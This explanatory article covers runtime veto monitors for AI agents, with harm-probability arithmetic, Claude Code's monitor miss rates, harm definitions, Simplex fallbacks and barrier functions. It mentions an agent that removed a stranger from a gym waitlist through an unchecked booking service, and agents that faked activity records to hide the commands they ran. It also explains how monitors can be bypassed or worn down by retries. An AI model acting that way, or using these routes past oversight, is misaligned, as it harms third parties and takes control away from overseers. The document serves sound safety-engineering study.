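# Runtime monitors that veto an AI agent's actions by estimated probability of harm

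## What a veto monitor does and when it can reduce harm

A veto monitor estimates how likely each action an AI agent proposes is to cause harm, and blocks the action when the estimate is too high. The agent may be a language model that runs commands on a company's servers, a learned controller that steers an aircraft, or any other system whose builders cannot vouch for its behaviour in advance, so they rely on a monitor that they can vouch for. Control engineers have worked with such monitors since the 1990s, and in August 2026 Anthropic made one the default on most paid plans of its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A veto monitor can reduce harm several-fold or increase it, depending on four numbers.

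### The monitoring loop

Suppose a company asks a software agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a database that appears from its name to be an old copy and proposes a command to delete it. Without a monitor, the command runs, and if the database holds live customer orders, the company loses them.

With a monitor, the command is checked before it runs. The monitor uses the command and any other information its designers provide, such as the user's request and a list of the programs that read from the database, to estimate the probability of harm, say 0.03. That is above the company's limit of 0.01, so the command does not run. The agent pauses, and a member of staff gets a message and decides whether to delete the database.

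The agent is the untrusted system that proposes actions, and the monitor is the trusted component that examines each proposal before it takes effect. The harm event, written H, is the yes-or-no outcome whose probability the monitor estimates, such as "within a day, the company loses customer records that no backup can restore". The harm probability is the chance that H occurs within the stated period if the proposed action goes ahead. The threshold is the harm probability at or above which the monitor blocks the action, and a decision to block is a veto. The fallback is whatever happens in place of a vetoed action. Here it is a pause and a question to a person, while in an aircraft it might be a simple backup controller.

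A veto monitor checks an action before the agent takes it because some actions cannot be undone. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the waitlist. The user immediately told the agent to reverse this, but it could not.

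A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful proposals that it lets through, and its false veto rate is the share of harmless proposals that it blocks. Making a monitor more cautious lowers its miss rate but raises its false veto rate. Anthropic's monitor, for example, runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter has flagged. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the review cut the false veto rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%.

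### Where the idea comes from

Several fields arrived at this loop in their own ways. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described a way to add new control software to a running system, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. According to Crenshaw (2008), the version that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001 switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to gain the features of the first and keep the safety of the second. Aerospace engineers call the wider family run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists nine other names for it, including "sandboxing" and "emergency braking". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning,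 where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its shield is a monitor, computed beforehand from a model of the environment, that restricts the learner to safe actions. For cases where nobody knows the right model, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a guardrail that weighs many theories of the world by how well they fit the data, and rejects an action if harm is too likely under a cautious but plausible theory.

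### Counting the harm that remains

Let q be the share of the agent's proposals that would cause the harm event if they ran. With no monitor, q is also the chance of harm per proposal. Let m be the miss rate, f the false veto rate, and h the chance that the fallback causes the harm event. Every proposal falls into one of four cases.

A harmful proposal that the monitor misses does its harm; this happens with probability qm. A harmful proposal that the monitor vetoes, with probability q(1 − m), leads to the fallback, which does harm with chance h. A harmless proposal that the monitor vetoes, with probability (1 − q)f, leads to the same fallback and the same chance h. A harmless proposal that passes adds nothing. The sum is the residual harm, the harm that remains with the monitor in place:

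residual harm = qm + q(1 − m)h + (1 − q)fh

The monitor is worth having, as far as safety goes, when this is less than q.

Take an agent that makes one harmful proposal in ten thousand (q = 0.0001), and a monitor that misses a tenth of these (m = 0.1) and blocks one harmless proposal in a hundred (f = 0.01). Per million proposals:

| Case | Proposals | Harms if h = 0.001 | Harms if h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
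| Harmful, missed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, vetoed | 90 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Harmless, vetoed | 9,999 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless, passed | 989,901 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the monitor | 1,000,000 | about 20 | about 111 |
| Total without it | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

If the fallback does harm once in a thousand uses, the residual harm is about 0.00002 per proposal, a fifth of what it would be without the monitor. Half of that comes from fallbacks used after false vetoes. If the fallback does harm once in a hundred uses, the residual harm is about 0.00011 per proposal, and the company would be safer without a monitor.

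The reason is that harmless proposals vastly outnumber harmful ones. Of the 10,089 vetoes in the table only 90 stop anything harmful, which is about 0.9%. Rearranging the formula turns this into a general rule: the monitor reduces harm only if

h < q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]

and the right-hand side is exactly the share of vetoes that stop a harmful proposal. So the fallback must do harm less often than the vetoes are right. The rule has an awkward consequence. If the agent's makers improve it tenfold, to q = 0.00001, and change nothing else, even the better fallback leaves a residual of about 0.000011, slightly worse than running the improved agent alone. A monitor that suits a bad agent may not suit a good one.

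Even with a perfectly safe fallback, residual harm cannot drop below qm, so a monitor that misses a tenth of harmful proposals can reduce harm at most tenfold.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, had already set out an account of this kind for aircraft subsystems. Their bound on risk adds the loss from a missed failure times its rate to the loss from a false alarm times its rate. Each rate includes an allowance for parts that the monitor shares with the system it watches, such as a common sensor. Unlike this bound, which weighs the two outcomes separately, the formula above counts every harm alike, so h should be reduced in proportion where the fallback's harm is milder than the agent's. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an elevator door that reopens when nobody is in the way. This false alarm does little harm, since people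 can almost always take the stairs.

Anthropic's coding monitor is close to that end of the scale. After a veto, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so a false veto usually leads to just one retry. American Airlines Flight 903 was at the other end. On 12 May 1997, as Littlewood and Rushby recount, its pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a succession of stalls. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the alarm triggered an automatic reset of the bus, and the cockpit instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. The case also shows that the formula oversimplifies by giving h a single value. False vetoes tend to occur in unusual situations, where a monitor's model of normal behaviour is unreliable, and these may also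 be the situations in which an interruption is most dangerous. If so, a value of h measured in routine operation will be too low.

The formula also treats each proposal as a separate event, but a vetoed agent can try again. Anthropic hands control to a person after three vetoes in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent kept proposing harmful variants, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. The monitor should judge similar variants similarly, which lowers the figure, but the reason given with each veto could help the agent avoid the next one, which raises it. Either way, the miss rate per proposal understates the risk from an agent that persists.

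### What "trusted" can mean

All of this assumes that someone knows m and f, or can at least bound them. Hobbs and colleagues call this problem "who checks the checker?", because a second monitor added to check the first would need a third to check it. Engineers have three ways to end this chain.

If a monitor is a small program with a precise specification, a mathematical proof can establish that it meets that specification on every input. Littlewood and Rushby also point to tools that generate a provably correct monitor directly from the specification. But such a proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right. The monitor on Flight 903, for example, worked correctly, detecting exactly what its designers had specified.

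Simplicity is a weaker reason for confidence than proof, though the two often occur together. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less, so an engineer can inspect its design and make a credible case that it contains no design faults.

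The third ground is testing, and it is nearly the only one for a monitor that is itself a large language model, because nobody can prove such a model correct or check it by reading through it. Test results depend heavily on the cases used. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while the monitor blocked 937, a miss rate of 11%. The testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at stake, but in practice the alternative to a monitor is often an inattentive person. On real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the monitor missed 17%, as noted earlier. That figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

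People sometimes use "trusted monitor" differently, to mean one with no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor is very unlikely to become dangerous through hidden aims if its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a monitor could meet all their conditions and still have a high miss rate.

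### Six conditions

For a monitor to reduce harm, six things have to hold. Each governs a term of the formula or the meaning of one.

1. The harm event must capture the danger. If H leaves something out, the agent can do it without the monitor counting a miss, and q and m will both look better than they are.

2. The fallback must be safe in the situations where vetoes occur. The arithmetic above sets the standard: h has to stay below the share of vetoes that are right, which for a rarely harmful agent can mean well under one in a hundred.

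3. The monitor's estimates must be accurate, above all near the threshold. If the true harm probability is 0.03 and the monitor puts it at 0.005, a threshold of 0.01 lets the action through.

4. The monitor's errors must be independent of the agent's. The term qm is correct without any such assumption as long as m is the miss rate on the harmful proposals that this particular agent makes. In practice people often measure m on staged attacks or on another agent's mistakes. If the cases that mislead the agent also mislead the monitor, the real m is higher than the measured one. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed versions of a program could not be relied on to fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

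5. The threshold must suit the costs. Lowering it reduces m and raises f, and the worked cases show how quickly false vetoes can use up the benefit. The fallback's own risk belongs in this comparison, and the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe accordingly withholds an answer when the predicted harm exceeds that of abstaining by more than a set margin.

6. No action may take effect unexamined. If a share u of harmful proposals bypasses the monitor, the effective miss rate rises from m to u + (1 − u)m; with m = 0.1, a bypass for one harmful proposal in five brings it to 0.28. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the monitor, on the ground that users can review such edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17% and attributed much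 of the gap to those edits. Agents can also open a bypass themselves. Lu and Bengio describe agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 that developed methods for making an activity record show one command when they had run another. A monitor that reads only the record would then be passing judgement on a command that never ran.

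## Stating the harm the monitor must predict

The probability that an action is harmful is undefined until the monitor's designers choose which outcome counts as harm (the event), how long to wait for it (the horizon), and what to compare it with (the baseline). Changing any of these choices can reverse the monitor's decision on the same action.

Suppose an agent looks after the server of an online shop. The server has a known security flaw, and the agent proposes to install a patch that fixes it. The threshold is 1%, and the probabilities, invented for illustration, are these:

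| Harm event | Horizon | If the agent installs the patch | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is offline for over ten minutes | One hour | 2% | 0.1% |
| An intruder copies customer records | One hour | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| An intruder copies customer records | Thirty days | 2% | 10% |

Even if every estimate is exactly right, the decision on the patch depends on how the harm is defined and whether the monitor considers what would happen without the patch. The monitor vetoes the patch if the harm is an outage, but allows it if the harm is the theft of records within an hour. If the harm is theft within thirty days, the probability rises to 2%, because an intruder may find another way in, and the monitor vetoes the patch. Without the patch, the probability would be 10%, so a monitor that vetoes only actions that raise the probability of harm would allow the patch.

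### The event

The most exact way to define H is to list the bad states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses models with a finite number of states, some marked as bad, and defines harm as reaching any of the bad ones. This definition leaves nothing to interpret, but it requires a model of everything the agent can affect, and few companies have one for their servers.

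In their 2024 paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues require only that harm be a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Sometimes the data record harm directly, as when a log lists outages. Otherwise something has to label the outcome, such as a language model that has learned what people want to avoid, and its labels may be unreliable.

Designers can also describe H in ordinary words and have the monitor treat the ambiguity as another source of uncertainty. Suppose H is "the patch disrupts the service", and the monitor gives a weight of 70% to the reading "offline for over ten minutes" and 30% to "any interruption". The patch always restarts the server, which takes thirty seconds, and has a 2% chance of taking the service offline for over ten minutes. The harm probability is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1, or about 31%, and nearly all of it comes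 from uncertainty about the wording. Ambiguity makes the monitor more likely to veto in this case, but it can also make a veto less likely. A dangerous reading with a weight of only 0.5% adds at most half a percentage point to the harm probability, which is too little to trigger a veto by itself.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people. Their examples include a system reducing humans' ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, and a single actor gaining economic or political resources beyond a set limit. They concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. This reduces the concern about training the predictor, but an agent that keeps looking for a way past the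 vetoes still puts optimisation pressure on H.

### Whether harm needs a "what if"

People often use "harm" to mean only the bad outcomes that an action caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients live, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm by how much better off a person would have been under a default action. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

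Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they apply a numerical version to the two treatments, with a cure as the default. Treatment 2 then harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die under it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. They object to making non-treatment the default because a doctor who never treats anyone would then harm nobody.

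Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that whoever asks about harm must choose a suitable one. If guidelines call for Treatment 1 and the doctor does nothing, the natural comparison is with Treatment 1, so the doctor has done harm. They also argue that the rival definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. The rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though another sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried to help.

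Bengio and colleagues don't take a side in this dispute. Their method needs only an event that either happens or doesn't, and either definition can supply one, such as "the patient dies and would have lived untreated". But nobody can observe whether a dead patient would have lived untreated. The two treatments have identical recovery rates, so they can't be distinguished by outcome data alone, and the 10% figure depends on a causal model of the disease. "The shop is offline for over ten minutes" is a cruder event, but anyone with an accurate log can check it. An event like this is better for most monitors, because their builders will need to test the estimates against what happened. A yes-or-no event also doesn't measure severity, so a designer who wants to distinguish a ten-minute outage from a ten-day one needs two events, each with its own threshold.

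### The horizon

The shortest horizon is the next step. In a simple version that Bengio and colleagues describe, the monitor considers each state s′ that could follow from taking action a in state s, and weights the chance that s′ is harmful by the chance of reaching it:

P(H | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H | s′)

This misses harm that takes several steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads the emails, saves them to a working file and sends the team a message through an outside email service. Each step looks like ordinary work, but the message contains raw customer data.

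They ran an agent through 40 simulated tasks, 357 runs in all, and rated its situation after each step on a five-level scale from "safe" to "violated". From the "mild" level, the estimated chance of a violation was 13% at the next step and 46.3% within five steps. A monitor with a 20% threshold would therefore step in if it looked five steps ahead, but not if it looked only one step ahead. With no time limit, the estimated chance was 100% from every level, because their model has no state in which the task is safely over. Yet 171 of the runs had ended without a violation. A monitor that used this model to estimate the chance of the agent ever causing harm would have to veto every action. Heck and colleagues do limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state, but they assume that at least one course of action stays within that limit.

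A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violating test runs and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, which looks several steps ahead and knows the type of task, caught 94.7% and flagged 11.8%. This improvement is weaker evidence for looking further ahead than it appears, because the type of task alone predicts most violations. Across all their runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%).

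The step-by-step judge also had no memory of earlier steps, which is a separate limitation from a short horizon. A monitor with a record of the agent having just read private emails could veto the outgoing message by predicting only one step ahead. Predicting further ahead matters when vetoing the last step would be too late to prevent the harm, or when no single step is decisive. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that makes healthy users gradually more vulnerable over many turns that each seem acceptable.

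A longer horizon makes the probability of harm harder to estimate, because it depends on what the agent will do later and whether the monitor will stop it. If the estimate assumes that the monitor will veto later harmful actions, reading the private emails looks harmless, but preventing harm then depends entirely on catching the message that sends them.

The evidence on whether language models can predict this far ahead is mixed. One of the more favourable results concerns *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail that predicts the consequences of a computer-using agent's actions. The paper reports that such guardrails recognise long-term risks better than those that react only to the current step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked seven models to predict whether actions up to six steps ahead in recorded runs would be risky.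 Models that did well on the nearest steps often did worse on later ones, and a model could have high overall accuracy yet miss many risks, because most actions are harmless. When they let predictions block actions, all four agents they tested followed the safety rules better in digital workflows, by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, however, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety fell for three of the four agents, in one case by 7 points.

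A horizon should be long enough for the harm to appear, and not much longer. For the patch, an hour is enough to see an outage, but a theft of records may take a month to appear. One monitor can estimate the probability of both harms, each over its own horizon.

### The baseline

An absolute probability leaves out what happens after a veto. If the monitor vetoes the patch because of the 2% risk of theft, the server stays unpatched and the risk is 10%.

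The 2026 measure that Bengio and colleagues propose includes this comparison. It uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

rise = log-odds of H if the system releases its output − log-odds of H if it abstains

Their system releases predictions, but the formula also works for actions. Installing the patch raises the probability of an outage from 0.1% to 2%, so the log-odds rise by about 3.0, from −6.91 to −3.89. It lowers the probability of theft from 10% to 2%, so the log-odds fall by about 1.7. A monitor that vetoes any rise above 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, would block the patch if H were the outage and allow it if H were the theft, but the measure doesn't show which harm matters more.

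Both probabilities concern what would happen if the system were made to act or to abstain, which can differ from what usually accompanies the action. If administrators mostly install emergency patches on servers already under attack, past records will show many thefts after patches. A monitor that learned only this pattern would wrongly treat patching as a cause of theft.

Because the measure uses log-odds, a small increase in the probability of a rare harm can score higher than a much larger increase in the probability of a common one. An action that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand scores 2.3. One that raises it from 30% to 40% scores only 0.44, though it adds about eleven thousand times as much probability. Bengio and colleagues keep the log-odds finite by raising any probability below a set floor to that floor. With a floor of one in ten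 thousand, the first action would score zero, so the choice of floor can affect which actions are vetoed as much as the choice of threshold does.

They also acknowledge an important limit, that the measure assumes abstaining is the conservative choice. They say that where abstaining carries its own risk, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a monitor of actions needs a cautious default action or policy to compare with. The unpatched server is such a case. If the baseline risk of theft is 10%, a poor patch that leaves a 9% risk would pass, even if a better patch were available.

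The same problem arose in research on side effects in reinforcement learning. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent measured against doing nothing receives no penalty for side effects that doing nothing would also cause. For a car, a better baseline might be to follow the road, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Carrying on would have injured him more, but Bob says he could have steered round the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. Steering into the fence was therefore better for Bob than carrying on but, if he is right, worse than alerting him.

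For a veto monitor, the sensible baseline is what the fallback will do, as in the residual-harm formula. But each comparison still starts from the current state. If the monitor has already let the agent switch off a firewall, the extra risk of theft becomes part of the baseline for the next action. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, using a system that always abstains as the baseline.

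### When the record is wrong

A monitor learns about harm from records such as outage logs and incident reports, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of what H means. Under the occurrence theory, H is true when harm has occurred, and under the record theory, H is true when the record shows harm. While the record is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot favour either. If the monitor initially assigns the occurrence theory three times the probability of the record theory, that ratio will be the same after a million accurate entries.

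When the record fails, the monitor becomes more confident in the wrong theory. Suppose the patch also breaks the outage log, and the shop goes offline for an hour without an entry. The missing entry fits the record theory but not the occurrence theory. An agent could exploit this by steering towards situations in which harm goes unrecorded. Some agents at OpenAI already had a way to do this, because they had made an activity record show a different command from the one they had run.

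Bengio and colleagues propose counting interference with the record as harm. Their guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. If the bar for plausibility is low enough, both theories will very likely stay above it as long as the record has not failed. If tampering counts as harm under the occurrence theory, that theory predicts harm from an action that would corrupt the record, and the guardrail can reject the action even though the record theory predicts no harm.

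The proposal is meant to prevent the first act of tampering, because after that the false entries count as evidence against the theory that could have prevented the next one. It also needs a definition of interference that is narrow enough to allow routine maintenance, such as a patch that deliberately changes how the logging software keeps records, but broad enough not to leave gaps for an agent to find. Designers can rely less on that definition by keeping a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as the results of an uptime check run from outside the company's network.

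## Providing a safe action to take after a veto

If a monitor vetoes every steering command in a fast-moving car, the car keeps going straight. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback action before deciding what the monitor may allow, because an action is acceptable only if the fallback can still prevent harm afterwards. Control engineers worked this out for machines in the 1990s, and much of their reasoning applies to software agents.

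### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had shown that a process change would improve its products. The line manager blocked the change because the last attempt to modify the control software had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. Running copies of the software on several computers and following the majority did not make upgrades easier. An upgrade to a minority of the computers had no effect because it was outvoted, while a single bug in an upgrade to the majority could bring down the system.

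In their alternative, Simplex, whether a controller is acceptable depends on what happens to the machine, so two controllers can give quite different commands and both be acceptable. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when the machine approaches danger. The high-performance controller corresponds to the agent, the simple controller to the fallback, and the decision module to the monitor.

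In the 1995 design, the agent can reach the rest of the system only through the trusted safety unit, so it cannot bypass the checks. The safety unit can also have priority on the processor, so it still gets computing time if the agent is stuck in a loop. Sha and his co-authors demonstrated the design on a computer balancing an upright pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The audience's changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

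Why should one simple backup be better than several good programs? In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust software. Lecture slides based on his own, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the argument as a formula. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

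where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose a team that spends its whole budget on one complex program achieves a reliability of 90%. Three teams with a third of the budget each would achieve only 0.9³, or 73%, and a majority vote among their programs would be right 82% of the time, even if the programs failed independently. Now suppose the original team spends half its budget on the complex program and half on a backup with a tenth of the complexity. The complex program's reliability falls to 81%, but the backup's is about 98%, and if the switch between them works, the system stays safe at least that often. The formula is an assumption, chosen to fit the observations that complex programs have more bugs and that the last few bugs are the hardest to find. The exact figures mean little, but the direction of the result is plausible.

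The slides also describe a student, Joe, who must write a sorting routine. He knows a slow method well and has a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. A fast, correct routine earns an A, a slow, correct one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe can run the fast method, check whether the list is in order, and use the slow method if it isn't, which guarantees at least a B. This works because a failed sort does no damage if Joe has kept the original list. A car that has come too close to a wall can't go back to where it was, so its monitor has to switch before anything goes wrong.

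### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The recoverable set excludes states like this one because it contains only those from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The set therefore depends on both the fallback and the machine, and a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

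A car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. The state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away.

Few machines have such a simple formula, so engineers often use a Lyapunov function to identify a region of states known to be recoverable. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, rather like its stored energy. The number is zero at the state where the fallback would bring the system to rest and positive everywhere else, and it always falls while the fallback is in control. If the number starts below some level, it therefore stays below that level. If every state below the level is allowed, all of them are recoverable.

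One of the examples in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial can be pictured as a cart on a track. The cart must stay within one metre of the centre and below one metre per second. With x as its position and v as its velocity, the fallback accelerates it at −x − v, like a spring and a damper pulling it towards the centre. The Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under the fallback, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², so it falls unless the cart is at rest in the centre. All states with V up to 1 are within the limits on position and speed, so the monitor can treat them as recoverable. A cart 0.5 metres out and moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second has V = 0.625 and is safe. At 0.8 metres and 0.8 metres per second, V is about 1.6. The cart is still within its limits, but the fallback could not stop it from running past one metre.

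The region is smaller than it could be. A cart standing still at 0.95 metres has V = 1.08, so the monitor would veto, even though the fallback would bring the cart back without trouble. This is a common drawback of Lyapunov functions, which give a guarantee but also cause some false vetoes.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the method to a neural network balancing a pole on a rotating arm. They looked for the largest ellipsoid of states from which the simple controller was certain to recover. For a small rover, whose possible accidents are hard to capture in equations, they built a monitor that used limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Such limits are easy to check, but somebody still has to show that the rover can stop within them.

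### Vetoing while the fallback still works

A monitor that vetoes only when the system reaches the edge of the recoverable set will be too late. Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it brakes at once, it stops in 20²/10 = 40 metres. The monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, and the agent may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between decisions.

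If the monitor allows the agent to accelerate, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres before the next decision. By then it is travelling at 20.2 metres per second, and stopping takes 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres. The obstacle must therefore be at least 42.8 metres away when the monitor allows the action. The same sum for other proposals gives:

| Proposed action for the next 0.1 seconds | Distance covered | Braking distance afterwards | Distance needed now |
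|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 40.80 m | 42.8 m |
| Hold the speed | 2.00 m | 40.00 m | 42.0 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.98 m | 38.03 m | 40.0 m |

Suppose the monitor checked only whether the car could stop from its present position. At 40.5 metres from the obstacle it could, so the monitor would let the agent accelerate. A tenth of a second later the car would be 38.5 metres away and need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor would then veto the agent's action, but even with the brakes working perfectly, the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 5 metres per second.

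So the monitor has to predict whether the fallback will still work after one more action. Hobbs and colleagues' basic algorithm for Simplex computes the state that the proposed action would lead to, and allows the action only if that state is recoverable. This rule also makes long horizons easier to handle, because the monitor doesn't have to predict everything the agent will do later. If the agent's next proposal is dangerous, the monitor can veto it and the fallback will still work.

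When the fallback is uncertain, the monitor should estimate the chance of harm if the agent takes this action and the fallback then takes over. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the road is wet, in which case the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. Accelerating for one more step then requires 53.0 metres. At any distance between 42.8 and 53.0 metres, the harm probability of accelerating is 3%. A monitor with a 1% threshold must therefore start vetoing acceleration at 53.0 metres, just as it would if the road were certainly wet.

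Worn brakes would have a similar effect, and the monitor might be unable to detect them. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handled software failures efficiently but may not work after physical ones, because damage can change how the machine responds. The simple controller's verification would then no longer apply, because it was done for the undamaged machine.

### Correcting the action

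Switching to full braking at 42.8 metres is safe but unpleasant. If the monitor returns control to the agent as soon as the car is recoverable again, control may alternate rapidly between the agent and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and uncomfortable passengers among the consequences. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition for release. Another is to replace the agent's action with the nearest safe one.

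Control barrier functions are the usual tool for this. A barrier function h is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its boundary. For the car, with d as the distance to the obstacle, h = d − v²/10, which is the distance left over after braking. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. If h may fall by at most h metres per second, the acceleration u has to satisfy

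u ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second, this allows the agent's full acceleration of 2 metres per second squared at distances of 68 metres or more. At 60 metres the agent may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder, and at 40 metres it must brake at the full 5. Within these limits, the filter chooses the acceleration closest to the one the agent proposed.

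Engineers call such a filter minimally invasive because it keeps each correction as small as possible, but in this example it starts to interfere 25 metres before the switching monitor would. A looser limit on h would make it wait longer and then brake more sharply. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) describes an intermediate design that mixes the commands of the main and backup controllers in proportions that depend on the distance to the boundary.

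Correction needs actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles. A formula can't slightly adjust a command to delete a database to make it safer. Someone could replace it with a command to rename the database, but they would need to understand what the original command is for.

### Checking the fallback as the system runs

Proving in advance that a fallback works can be harder than building it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that a 1998 method by Seto and colleagues can compute a fallback and a switching rule for systems with linear equations and linear limits, but that no direct method exists for other systems. The paper's own version of Simplex does not require anyone to verify the fallback.

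At each step, the agent proposes a command, and the backup controller computes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state the system can hold indefinitely, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the plan. If every state along the way is safe, the monitor stores the plan and carries out the agent's command. If the plan fails the test, or the test takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

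The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe stored plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so there is always a safe plan to follow, however badly the agent and the backup controller behave. This assumes that the monitor correctly judges which plans are safe, which requires an accurate model. The proof also holds for a monitor that rejects every new plan and never lets the agent do anything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that a good agent keeps control if the backup controller and the monitor are also good enough.

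They tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks developed to avoid collisions between two aircraft, which they adapted to larger groups. In the table, "networks alone" means the networks could override the agent's flight path without a runtime check. A separation under 500 feet counts as a near collision, and the monitor's limit was 1,500 feet.

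| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

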